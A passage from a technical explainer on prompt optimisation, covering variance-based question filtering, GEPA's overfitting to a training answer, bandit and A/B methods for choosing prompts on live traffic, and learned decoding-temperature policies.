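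Zero is correct here because neither prompt is better overall. The shop would do better with a third prompt that handles both tickets, or with a different prompt for each kind of ticket, but the average score doesn't move the policy toward either option.

Gao and colleagues measured both variances on the real tasks, using 16 prompts from the untrained policy and 128 responses to each question. The variance among system prompts was much larger than the variance among responses on IFBench, and smaller on AIME. Averaging over more questions reduced the variance among system prompts on both tasks. With the number of responses per question fixed, the signal-to-noise ratio fell on AIME and stayed constant on IFBench.

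If how well a prompt works on one question were unrelated to how well it works on the others, signal and noise would both shrink in proportion to $1/K$ and their ratio would stay constant. If a prompt that works on one question tended to work on the others, the ratio would rise. They read the constant ratio on IFBench as a sign of this tendency, but the formula supports a weaker conclusion. The falling ratio on AIME is more striking, because it implies that, on balance, prompts that do better on one question do worse on others.

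They also trained on ten AIME questions one at a time, with three runs for each. Training reward improved more on questions whose success rate varied more between system prompts, and the relation was roughly linear. So some of the questions in the flat 30-question run were learnable on their own.

### Training on two questions

The p1 method keeps only a few questions and then trains as before. The untrained policy writes a set of candidate system prompts, and the task model answers every question many times under each. For every possible subset of a chosen size, usually two questions, the software computes the variance of the candidates' average scores and subtracts an estimate of the noise. It then keeps the subset with the largest result. Thirty questions give 435 pairs. Because the method uses the average score across each pair, it avoids pairs whose questions favor opposite prompts,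 as the two tickets did.

Without the subtraction, the filter would favour questions with success rates near 50%, where random variation is greatest. Gao and colleagues also rejected the ratio of signal to noise as a criterion, because it is unstable and favours questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, where noise is small.

The filter itself needs 61,440 rollouts if it uses 16 candidates and 128 responses per question, as in the variance measurements. That is as many as 64 steps of the full AIME run use with two responses per question.

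The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model. HMMT is another mathematics competition. Every method could run for up to three days on four data-centre graphics cards.

| Training questions from AIME 2024 | Gain in training reward | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 47.03 | 54.38 | 40.68 | 27.89 |
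| GEPA, 15 for training and 15 for validation | – | 46.87 | 54.22 | 40.57 | 27.08 |
| All 30 | 0 | 47.24 | 54.58 | 40.26 | 27.04 |
| Four selected | 0.04 | 48.23 | 55.68 | 42.08 | 28.13 |
| Two selected, numbers 1 and 23 | 0.21 | 54.01 | 62.24 | 45.42 | 29.40 |
| Two selected, numbers 17 and 27 | 0.09 | 50.10 | 57.24 | 42.34 | 28.27 |
| One selected, number 23 | 0.07 | 47.81 | 55.21 | 41.25 | 27.98 |
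| One selected, number 25 | 0.07 | 44.95 | 51.25 | 38.59 | 26.09 |

Each score is an average over 64 responses to each question. For AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, chance variation in the responses gives a standard error of at most about 1.1 points. The seven-point gain from questions 1 and 23 is well beyond that, but the gain from four questions is not. The best prompt also improved a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

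The filter did not help GEPA. GEPA scored 46.72 on AIME 2025 with questions 1 and 23 for training and the other 28 for validation, and 46.35 with the two sets swapped.

It seems odd that training on two questions worked better than training on thirty that include them. Gao and colleagues suggest that a cleaner signal lets the policy move further from its starting point, whereas noise keeps the run on all thirty close to it. The filter replaces the correct objective, which gives the policy almost no direction, with a different one that gives it direction, so whether the resulting prompt helps on other questions is partly luck. The two pairs in the table both ranked near the top of the filter's list, but their results differ by almost four points. Training on a single question overfitted, and training on question 25 lowered accuracy below the original model's on all four tests.

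The gains were much smaller with Qwen3-1.7B as the task model. The best pair raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 35.63 to 36.98 and slightly lowered it on HMMT February 2026. Training on a single question increased the training reward by 0.29, more than in any other run on AIME, but accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped to 34.11.

The filter hurt performance on IFBench. With all 64 questions, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 35.03% to 39.46%, about the same as GEPA's 39.12%. It reached only 37.41% with 16 selected questions, 35.71% with four and 35.37% with one. Meanwhile, the gain in training reward grew from 0.15 with the full set to 0.38 with one question. The smaller model showed the same pattern. When the full set gives a usable signal, discarding questions only makes overfitting easier. An operator can check this beforehand by measuring the two variances, although that takes thousands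 of rollouts.

The experiments cover two small models and binary rewards. The decomposition extends easily to other rewards, since the proof works for any variance among responses until its last step, which substitutes $p_n(1-p_n)$, the variance of a binary reward. But Gao and colleagues did not test the filter with graded rewards or establish when success on a subset predicts success on the full set.

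### A general prompt and a memorised one

The prompt that scored 54.01 contains almost no mathematics. It tells the model to restate the problem, write out its thoughts as plain text with every doubt and dead end, and then give the answer. It ends with leftover instructions to wait for a problem, which apparently did little harm. The prompt from the other pair, which scored 50.10, goes further and demands reasoning that sounds like "a confused, slow, and imperfect human", including wrong guesses.

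Part of this came from the researchers. They gave the policy a fixed request for a competition mathematics system prompt, and that request included the line "Instruct the model to think and reason like a human." Training seems to have pushed that idea to an extreme. The benefit may come simply from longer reasoning, which would fit the weak results with Qwen3-1.7B, since that model ran in a thinking mode that already reasons at length before answering.

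GEPA's prompt for the same model starts with general advice and then gets more specific. It covers a game in which players remove one or four tokens, with a limit of 2024, and a list of numbers with a unique mode. Near the end, it works through one geometry question from the training set. It gives the coordinates of the points, finds a squared distance of 7/16, and adds 7 and 16. The last line of the prompt is "Final answer must be 23".

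Anyone who uses this prompt sends that instruction with every question. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was still 46.87%, almost the same as without any optimisation, so someone checking only the test score would have missed the problem.

GEPA's language model reads failed runs, including the questions, and can copy what it reads into the prompt. The policy in p1 receives only its fixed request and a score, so it can still overfit to a question but cannot copy the question's text. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, gives the same warning about GEPA's feedback on individual examples, and reports results from a test set that the optimiser was not given.

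Other optimisers that read their failures have had similar problems. In *SAGE* (2026), an agent-guided optimiser kept adding rules for confusing cases in FiNER, a financial labelling task. Its prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens and did poorly on the test set, while the prompts from two comparison methods levelled off near 3,000. On another task, the same optimiser produced the shortest prompts of the three methods.

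The search agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) recorded that topic-specific additions to an AIME prompt hurt validation accuracy even when they helped in training, and it switched to simplifying the prompt. On the 150-example test set, its final prompt scored 52.0% and the prompt with the highest validation accuracy scored 49.3%, a difference of four answers.

### Filtering less severely

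In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) also filtered their training questions, but kept about half or more of them. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to read ten of the task model's attempts and write one prompt for the whole benchmark. Before training, they ran the training questions five or six times with each of two sets of prompts, one that had done well in preliminary experiments and one that had done badly. They kept a question only if the task model answered it correctly more often with the better prompts. This removed questions that the task model always or never answered correctly, and those on which the worse prompts did better.

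Five runs are a small sample, though, so a question with a true success rate of 50% under both sets would pass by chance about 38% of the time.

Training tested up to 12,800 prompts on ten questions each, which required up to roughly 128,000 answers from the task model even at one answer per question. A run took 9 to 14 hours on five graphics cards. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the trained model's prompts averaged 51.6% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for prompts written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The trained model's prompts also beat GEPA's on two of three benchmarks. All of these comparisons used unfiltered test questions.

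These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. Singhal and colleagues also kept only benchmarks on which more reasoning effort raised the task model's accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more. An operator whose task benefits less from better reasoning should expect smaller gains.

Similar filters are common when reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but they select questions by a different criterion. Weight training compares several responses to the same question, so a question that the model gets right half the time is highly informative. In prompt tuning, such a question gives the noisiest possible reward, and it helps only if its success rate varies between system prompts.

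Gholipour et al. (2026) survey the filters for weight training in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* and caution that permanently removing questions changes the training distribution. At the support shop, if every candidate prompt handles the refund limit correctly, tickets about the limit show no variance and the filter drops them. A later prompt could then break the rule without losing any reward.

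### When no prompt makes a difference

Some of these tests no longer give a signal with newer models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) reports that qwen3.8-flash answered all 60 questions from AIME 2024 and 2025 correctly, so every $p_n$ is 1 and both variance terms are zero. The signal also disappears at the bottom of the scale. When Yang and Li limited the model's output to 150 tokens, all six of their optimisation procedures stayed at the lowest score.

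Yang and Li's version of GEPA ran for 28 rounds on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, without accepting a new prompt. They conclude that a better prompt can fix formatting and instruction-following errors but cannot supply missing knowledge. That agrees with the contrast between IFBench and AIME, though it doesn't explain the seven points that p1 gained on AIME 2025. Many of their comparisons use only 20 test examples, too few to rule out modest gains.

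*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) attributes failed optimisation instead to the kinds of edits that optimisers make. Across several optimisers and models, edits that made a prompt more complex or added instructions about how to follow instructions were associated with worse results on mathematics and on questions that require linking several facts. Step-by-step edits were associated with better results on logical tasks. On this view, the failures are systematic, and more rollouts would not prevent them. If an optimiser proposes only harmful edits, it can do no better than keep the original prompt, even with a perfectly accurate reward.

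These are associations in observed data, and both explanations can be true. For AIME, the p1 experiment supports the variance explanation, because the same policy with the same fixed request found much better prompts after the training questions changed.

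## Choosing among prompts with live user traffic

Once the support shop has two or more finished prompts, it can use real tickets to choose among them without writing new ones. The shop divides its customers among a short list of prompts and learns from the outcomes, but each trial of a bad prompt now affects a real customer.

### The A/B test

In an A/B test, the shop randomly assigns each customer to prompt A or prompt B and compares the success rates after a preset number of conversations. That number depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, the significance level, and the power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when the prompts are equally good. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of that smallest size.

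Suppose A resolves 70% of tickets and B resolves 72%. With $n$ conversations per prompt, the observed gap has a variance of $(0.70\times0.30+0.72\times0.28)/n=0.4116/n$. A gap counts as significant at 5% if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of tests to reach that point, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, so

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.4116}{0.02^2}\approx 8{,}100.$$

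A common correction, which accounts for successes being whole numbers, raises this to about 8,200 per prompt, or 16,400 in total. At 500 tickets a day, the test takes 33 days, plus a week to see whether the last customers come back.

The shop also has to avoid stopping the test the first time the difference looks significant. Each extra check is another opportunity for a random difference to look significant, which pushes the rate of false alarms above 5%.

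During the test, 8,200 conversations run on the worse prompt, and about 164 more of them fail than would have failed with B.

### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

Bandit algorithms reduce this cost by moving customers towards the better prompt while results are still coming in. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's unknown success rate. It usually starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures the distribution becomes Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$, which is narrower and centred close to the observed rate. For each new customer, the software:

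1. draws one success rate at random from each prompt's distribution;
2. serves the prompt with the highest draw;
3. adds the outcome to that prompt's successes or failures.

A prompt's share of the traffic therefore equals the current probability that it is the best one. If A and B have each handled 100 conversations, with observed rates of 70% and 72%, B gets 62% of the next customers. If the rates stay the same, B gets 84% after 1,000 conversations each and 99.8% after 8,200 each.

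*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) applies the same Beta distributions to system prompts for multiple-choice questions and draws from them repeatedly to estimate which prompt is best. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (2025) uses Thompson sampling at an earlier stage, to choose the strategy a language model uses to revise a prompt. One option is to leave the prompt unchanged.

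Upper-confidence-bound rules, or UCB, involve no random draws. The standard version gives prompt $k$ the score

$$\hat p_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}},$$

where $\hat p_k$ is its observed success rate, $n_k$ the number of conversations it has handled and $t$ the total for all prompts. The software serves the prompt with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a prompt gets more customers and slowly grows while the prompt waits, so every prompt eventually gets another turn.

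After 1,000 conversations each, the bonus is about 12 percentage points for both prompts, and B's score leads A's by 84.3 to 82.3. If B's observed rate stays at 72%, B gets roughly the next 420 customers before A's score overtakes it. The rule keeps sending many customers to A because the bonuses are large compared with the two-point gap.

### What a bandit saves and what it gives up

With only A and B on the list, no algorithm can save more than the 164 tickets. An algorithm can save many more when the list includes a very bad prompt. Suppose the shop adds a third prompt that resolves only 50% of tickets. An equal split would give it 8,200 conversations, and about 1,800 more of them would fail than if B had handled them. Under Thompson sampling, once each prompt has handled 50 conversations and resolved them at its true rate, the bad prompt gets less than about 1% of the traffic.

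In exchange, the shop learns less about the prompts it serves less often. If B gets 90% of the 16,400 conversations, A has only 1,640, and the chance of detecting the two-point gap falls from 80% to about 39%, even if the shop fixes that split in advance. A bandit's split also depends on the results, so a prompt with an unlucky start gets few further customers and its average has little chance to recover. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for this.

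None of that matters much to a shop that only wants to resolve more tickets. But deciding whether B's improvement justifies a longer, more expensive prompt requires a good estimate of how large the improvement is.

### Finding the best of many prompts on a fixed budget

Sometimes the shop cares only about which prompt it ends up using. It might test thirty candidates on old tickets, where a failure harms nobody but every model call costs money. Statisticians call this kind of problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, argued that it fits prompt selection better than UCB, which spends much of its budget collecting rewards from prompts that already look good.

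Sequential halving, one of the methods tested, divides the call budget into equal phases and drops the worse half of the remaining prompts after each one. With 30 prompts and 150 calls, there are five phases of 30 calls. Every prompt gets one call in the first phase, the surviving 15 get two each in the second, and the last two get about 15 each in the fifth.

With this budget and GPT-3.5 as the task model, sequential halving chose prompts that were on average 15% more accurate, in relative terms, than those chosen by an equal split, and 5% more accurate than those chosen by UCB. The averages cover 12 tasks, which Shi and colleagues picked from 47 because the candidate prompts were neither nearly all perfect nor nearly all useless. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 calls per prompt all the methods did about equally well.

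They also tested 150 prompts with only 100 calls, too few to try each prompt once, so the software had to estimate an untried prompt's performance from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One version groups similar prompts, looks for the best group and then searches within it. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) adds another choice, the number of answers to sample for each request. Its method uses part of the call budget to screen prompts quickly with one answer per call, and keeps only the top few for the full search.

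Early elimination works when the prompts differ a lot. If the shop's best prompt resolved 72% of tickets and the other 29 resolved about 70%, around 21 prompts would succeed on their first ticket, but only 15 could advance. The best prompt would be eliminated in the first phase about half the time, which is hardly better than picking the survivors at random.

### When users can only compare two replies

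Many tasks have no outcome as clear as a resolved ticket. People also find it hard to give a reply a consistent score out of ten, but they can usually say which of two replies they prefer. A dueling bandit learns from such choices. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, gave each prompt a hidden score $u$ and assumed that users prefer A's reply to B's with probability

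$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}.$$

After every comparison, their software retrains a small neural network that predicts a prompt's score from its embedding. It then compares the prompt with the highest predicted score against the prompt with the highest sum of predicted score and uncertainty bonus. The bonus is larger for prompts that differ from the first prompt and from those already tried. At the end, the software recommends the tried prompt with the highest predicted score.

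Averaged over 30 tasks, this method found better prompts than random search and two other dueling methods. When asked to pick the larger of two animals, the task model scored 30% with the first recommended prompt, 55% with the one recommended after 60 comparisons, and 100% with the one recommended after 120. On a sentiment task, the recommended prompt still scored zero after 60 comparisons but reached 90% after 120.

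But Lin and colleagues simulated every preference. For these tasks they used each prompt's accuracy on a labelled dataset as $u$. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the formula implies that a prompt with 100% accuracy beats one with 0% in only 73% of comparisons, and that a 72% prompt beats a 70% prompt in 50.5%. Detecting the second difference with the error rates of the A/B test would take about 78,000 comparisons. Real users may favour the more accurate prompt more consistently, though they may also prefer a reply for reasons unrelated to whether it solves their problem. The shop would also have to show each customer two replies, which is inconvenient for someone trying to resolve a late delivery.

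*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) avoids that burden by having a language model judge the pairs. With any judge, pairwise results don't always produce a winner, because prompt A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The designer then needs an extra rule for choosing the best prompt.

### Different prompts for different customers

The methods so far look for one prompt for everybody. A contextual bandit can choose a prompt for each ticket, using the terse one for delivery questions and the careful one for refund disputes. The simplest version runs Thompson sampling separately for each kind of ticket, but with twenty kinds, each sampler learns from only a fraction of the traffic. The usual alternative is a single model that predicts success from features of the customer, the ticket and the prompt, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Results from one kind of ticket then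 inform predictions for the others. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) uses a contextual bandit to choose among models instead of prompts.

A shop that has already served several prompts can learn from its logs before it experiments further. The difficulty is that the log records only what happened with the prompt each customer received. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each record. If the old policy chose prompt $a_i$ for ticket $x_i$ with probability $\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$, the estimated success rate of a new policy $\pi$ is

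$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,R_i.$$

Suppose the old software gave the careful prompt to a random 10% of refund disputes, and the shop wants to estimate what would happen if every dispute got it. In a log of 1,000 disputes, about 100 got the careful prompt, and each of those has a weight of 10, the inverse of its 10% probability. If 80 of the 100 were resolved, the estimated resolution rate is 80%. The shop therefore has to record the probability of each choice as well as the choice itself. If the old software never used the careful prompt for refunds, the shop can't make this estimate from the log. Thompson sampling leaves usable records because it keeps some randomness, while plain UCB gives every choice a probability of 0 or 1.

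With a thousand prompts, the weights become huge and the estimate depends on a few records. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, reduced the problem by using the text the task model produced. If two prompts lead to similar replies, a customer's reaction to one reply is also evidence about the other prompt. They tested this with 1,000 candidate prompts for writing film descriptions and 50,000 logged rounds, an average of 50 per prompt. Their method improved on descriptions written without any of these prompts by about five times as much, on average, as competing methods did.

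A model trained on film ratings supplied the rewards, so the result doesn't show how readers would react. In the simpler synthetic tests, competing methods performed much worse only when there were 500 or more prompts. A team with three prompts probably needs only ordinary importance sampling.

Logs are more informative when they contain every prompt's result on every query. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar built such logs from arithmetic benchmarks and six well-known prompts in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (2023). They trained a model to predict whether a given prompt would lead to a correct answer on a given question. This predictor picks a prompt for each new question without calling the language model, so choosing among 110 prompts for GPT-3.5 cost about $0.0006 per question, compared with $0.10 when GPT-3.5 evaluated its own answers.

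Prompt-OIRL did 8.8% better than always using the prompt with the best training record when the logs covered several prompts, and 24.3% better when they covered only one. The larger gain is partly due to having more prompts to choose from, because the comparison method had only one while Prompt-OIRL's predictor could also choose prompts absent from the logs. The predictor was also weak on the harder word problems in GSM8K. With GPT-3.5, it was right about 66% of the time, no better than the language model's check of its own answers. Customer logs would be harder still to learn from, because a customer doesn't receive six different answers to the same ticket.

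### A mental-health chatbot that tests prompts on its users

*SAGE* describes eight rounds of prompt tests that Slingshot AI ran on Ash, its live mental-health support chatbot. In each round, agents studied the latest conversations and proposed one to three revised system prompts, which clinical experts reviewed. An A/B test of about 48 hours then compared how often users came back the next day under the revised and current prompts. Slingshot excluded any revised prompt that did worse on checks for safety and sycophancy, then adopted the one with the largest gain, whether or not the gain was statistically significant. In one round, no revised prompt beat the current one.

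Multiplying the measured gains together gives a 29.4% improvement in next-day return, but this exaggerates the effect, because the winning candidate's measured gain is often partly luck. For example, if three prompts all resolve 70% of tickets and the shop tries each on 1,000, the one that scores highest will on average look 1.2 points better than it is. Slingshot corrected for this by shrinking each gain towards the average of all the candidates, which reduced the total to 13.2%.

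Only two of the eight rounds were significant on their own. The combined gain was distinguishable from zero from the fifth round onwards, if the rounds were independent. But some users may have taken part in several rounds, which would weaken that assumption. Return rates across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was changing in other ways too.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a much larger production test, with at least a million user prompts for each of three models. The models differed in their weights, so the test provides little evidence about choosing among prompts, but it shows roughly how much traffic some operators can use.

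### Late outcomes and changing users

Next-day return is a suitable reward for a 48-hour test. The shop's reward takes seven days to arrive, so at 500 tickets a day, 3,500 conversations are always waiting for a result. Between updates, Thompson sampling still divides customers among the prompts based on the latest results, while a UCB rule that updates its scores only when outcomes arrive would send them all to the same prompt.

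Missing outcomes can do more damage than late ones. If the shop relied on a survey that 10% of customers answer, it would need 82,000 conversations per prompt to collect 8,200 ratings. And if a prompt annoys customers so much that they close the window without answering, its average rating may go up because the average leaves them out.

Changing conditions affect a bandit more than an A/B test. Suppose two equally good prompts, A and B, each resolve 80% of their tickets in a quiet week and 60% in a busy one, with 1,000 tickets in total each week. The bandit splits the quiet week's tickets evenly, then by chance gives B 90% of the busy week's tickets. A's overall rate is 76.7% and B's is 67.1%, only because B handled more of the busy week's tickets. An even split in both weeks would have given each prompt 70%. The shop can limit the problem by comparing prompts only within the same period,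 by giving old results less weight, or by guaranteeing every prompt a minimum share of tickets.

Users also change what they ask for in response to the assistant. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models, though two system prompts could produce the same effect. Both models write usable emails for 90% of routine requests. The better model's emails are so good that most of its users return with a difficult request, while the other model's users mostly ask for another routine email. Over two turns, the better model succeeds 81% of the time and the weaker one 87%, even though the better model does at least as well on each kind of request. A live A/B test would therefore rank the models in the wrong order unless the operator also reported results by type of request, whereas a test on a fixed set of requests would rank them correctly.

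The same feedback makes conversations less informative than you would expect from their number. One odd reply can change the user's next message, which changes the next reply. In Li's simplified model, longer conversations improve the estimate only when this feedback is weak. When it is strong, the variance grows exponentially with the number of turns.

Tickets from the same customer are also related, so the shop should assign prompts by customer and increase the sample size to account for this. With three tickets per customer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the standard adjustment multiplies the required sample by $1+(3-1)\times0.2=1.4$, which raises the 8,200 conversations per prompt to about 11,500.

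All these corrections lengthen the test, which keeps more customers on the worse prompt. Slingshot has a policy against leaving users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse, so it kept no group on the original. It has therefore never compared Ash's current prompt directly with the original, and the 13.2% figure comes from linking the results of eight short tests.

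## Learning generation settings, reasoning effort and model choice

In any of these experiments, the shop could vary a generation setting instead of a prompt. A bandit compares two temperatures the same way it compares two system prompts. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also change the temperature before each token of a reply. Several research teams have trained policies to do this.

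### Temperature and top-p

Before it draws a token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, $\ell_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by the temperature $T$ and turns the results into probabilities:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

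Top-p removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set $S$ of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. It then divides each remaining probability by the total for $S$ so that they sum to 1 again.

Suppose the support assistant has written "We can offer you a" and only four tokens can follow.

| Next token | Logit | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=1$ with top-p 0.9 |
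|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% | 66.5% |
| replacement | 1 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| voucher | 0 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 9.0% |
| discount | −1 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% | 0% |

Temperature and top-p interact. A top-p of 0.9 removes one token at a temperature of 1 and two at 0.5. At a temperature of 2 it removes none, because the top three tokens have a combined probability of only 89.8%. An operator who tunes one setting and then the other can therefore miss the best combination.

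### A policy that sets both before every token

The best temperature may change within a single reply, because an order number has to be exact while the wording of the apology around it can vary. In *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to set the temperature and top-p before each token of a summary, keeping the language model's weights fixed.

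Before each token, the network receives four pieces of information:

- the average of the model's internal vectors for the text so far;
- the 50 highest logits;
- the number of tokens written;
- the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens.

The network turns these into a Gaussian distribution over two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The software draws both numbers and squeezes them into the permitted ranges:

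$$T=0.2+\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_1}},\qquad p=0.8+\frac{0.2}{1+e^{-u_2}}.$$

The temperature therefore lies between 0.2 and 1.2, and top-p between 0.8 and 1. If the software draws a $u_1$ above the mean and the summary then scores better than expected, the policy gradient raises the mean for similar situations. Bhardwaj and colleagues used PPO for the updates. Choosing the settings is a multi-step problem because every token changes the network's next input.

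ROUGE-L carries half of the reward's weight. It measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the generated summary. Smaller terms reward a suitable length and the use of longer words from the source. The reward also penalises summaries that repeat more than 30% of their words or end without punctuation. The software rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

| Model and texts | Greedy decoding | Fixed temperature of 0.3 | Learned policy | Change in reward during training |
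|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B, how-to articles | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.390 | +23% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, scientific papers | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | −4% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, book chapters | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.277 | +22% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, how-to articles | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.204 | −44% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, scientific papers | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.226 | +54% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, book chapters | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.147 | +57% |

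The learned policy scored between 6% and 77% higher than the fixed temperature. But these scores come from the same reward that the policy trained on, and the two fixed settings, greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.3, were both very cautious. Going from greedy decoding to 0.3 raised the score in all six cases, so a higher fixed temperature might have raised it further. An untrained network with outputs near zero would already use a temperature of about 0.7 and a top-p of about 0.9, which could explain why the policy won even in the two cases where its reward fell during training.

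The policy's results also depend heavily on the extra terms in the reward. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained and scored on ROUGE-L alone, using Granite and the scientific papers, the policy scored 0.169 and the fixed temperature scored 0.170. With the extra terms, the policy seems to have learned mainly to avoid repetition and to write summaries of the right length. That is useful with small models, which often get stuck in loops under greedy decoding, but it is weak evidence that choosing a temperature for each token improves the content of summaries.

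### Adding a module or retraining the model

Two closely related designs also learn the temperature, but they differ in what they train.

| Design | What training changes | The language model's own weights | When the temperature can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned decoding policy (March 2026) | A separate two-layer network | Fixed | Before every token |
| Adaptive Decoding (2024) | A three-layer module attached to the model's last layer | Fixed in the experiments | Once per reply, or before every token |
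| IntroLLM (February 2026) | A temperature module and the language model | Trained | At any token where the module decides to change it |

Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, gave their module a short list of temperatures, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The module reads the model's last internal vector and assigns a probability to each option. To train it, the software samples several replies to one prompt at temperatures drawn from the module. A reward model or a check against the correct answer scores the replies, and the software keeps the best and the worst. If $\tau^c$ is the temperature behind the best reply and $\tau^r$ the one behind the worst, the loss is

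$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{P(\tau^c)^\beta}{P(\tau^c)^\beta+P(\tau^r)^\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. It falls as the module shifts probability from $\tau^r$ to $\tau^c$. (When the temperature changes within a reply, each $P$ is the product over all its tokens.) The method adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model's weights on pairs of better and worse replies.

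The comparison with the worst reply is necessary because a temperature can appear often among the best replies just by being tried often. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, training on pairs of best and worst replies gave 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for training on the best replies alone.

Dhuliawala and colleagues trained one module for Llama 3.0-8B-Instruct on a mixture of arithmetic, story writing and general requests. It learned to use low temperatures for arithmetic and high ones for stories, and on average it beat every fixed temperature. Its margins on the general requests were small, with its replies winning 50.8% of comparisons against a fixed temperature of 0.4 and 54.9% against a fixed temperature of 1. On arithmetic, it only matched greedy decoding, as both scored 81.6%.

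The clearest case for changing the temperature within a reply came from an artificial task that required every sentence of a story to begin with "Ab". The module used an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the other tokens. But on the ordinary mixture, choosing one temperature per reply worked better than choosing one per token.

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model together with a module that sets its temperature. Their system, IntroLLM, decides whether to change the temperature and, if so, draws a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. GRPO updates the model's weights while treating the temperatures as given, and updates the module while treating the tokens as given. Both updates use the same reward for a correct answer.

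A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 22.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Training its weights at a fixed temperature of 1.2 raised the average to 39.6%, and IntroLLM, which also learns the temperature, raised it to 40.9%. Training at the fixed temperature therefore produced over nine-tenths of IntroLLM's improvement. The remaining 1.3 points could come from better temperatures at test time or from more varied attempts during training, which leave GRPO with fewer groups of identical rewards. The comparison can't separate these two effects because IntroLLM changes both at once.

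More frequent control did not always help either. In a test on three of the benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% with one temperature per problem, 47.9% with a new temperature drawn at every token, and 50.8% when the module decided when to change the temperature. Assigning credit is even harder here than in a support conversation, because hundreds or thousands of choices share a single reward.

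### Temperature tuning as a rival to a learned policy

The learned policy for summaries wasn't compared with a well-tuned fixed setting. *ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for masked diffusion language models. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, predicts a token for every blank at once rather than from left to right, keeps some of the predictions and repeats. With 256 positions and only eight calls to the model, it must fill about 32 positions per call. Tokens chosen in the same call can conflict because the model predicts each one without using the others as input.

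A decoding rule determines which positions to keep, and here it can also blank out earlier tokens so that the model predicts them again. The rule gives each position a score $s_i$, the model's probability for the token there, then draws positions one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. This is the temperature formula again, but $\tau$ now controls how randomly the rule picks positions and has no effect on the choice of words.

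ReMaRL adds a learned correction to each score. A network with about 300,000 parameters computes this correction from the model's internal vector, the position and whether the position is blank. GRPO trains the network on groups of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while the diffusion model stays frozen. The correction starts at zero, so training begins from the plain rule at $\tau=1$.

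A correction that merely doubled every score would have the same effect as halving the temperature. Shibaev and colleagues therefore tested how much tuning $\tau$ alone would improve accuracy, using 256 training questions each for mathematics and programming. The best value was 0.25 for both. The table gives accuracy in per cent with LLaDA-8B-Instruct. GSM8K and MATH500 contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval and MBPP contain programming tasks. The last column is the gain from tuning $\tau$ divided by ReMaRL's total gain over the plain rule.

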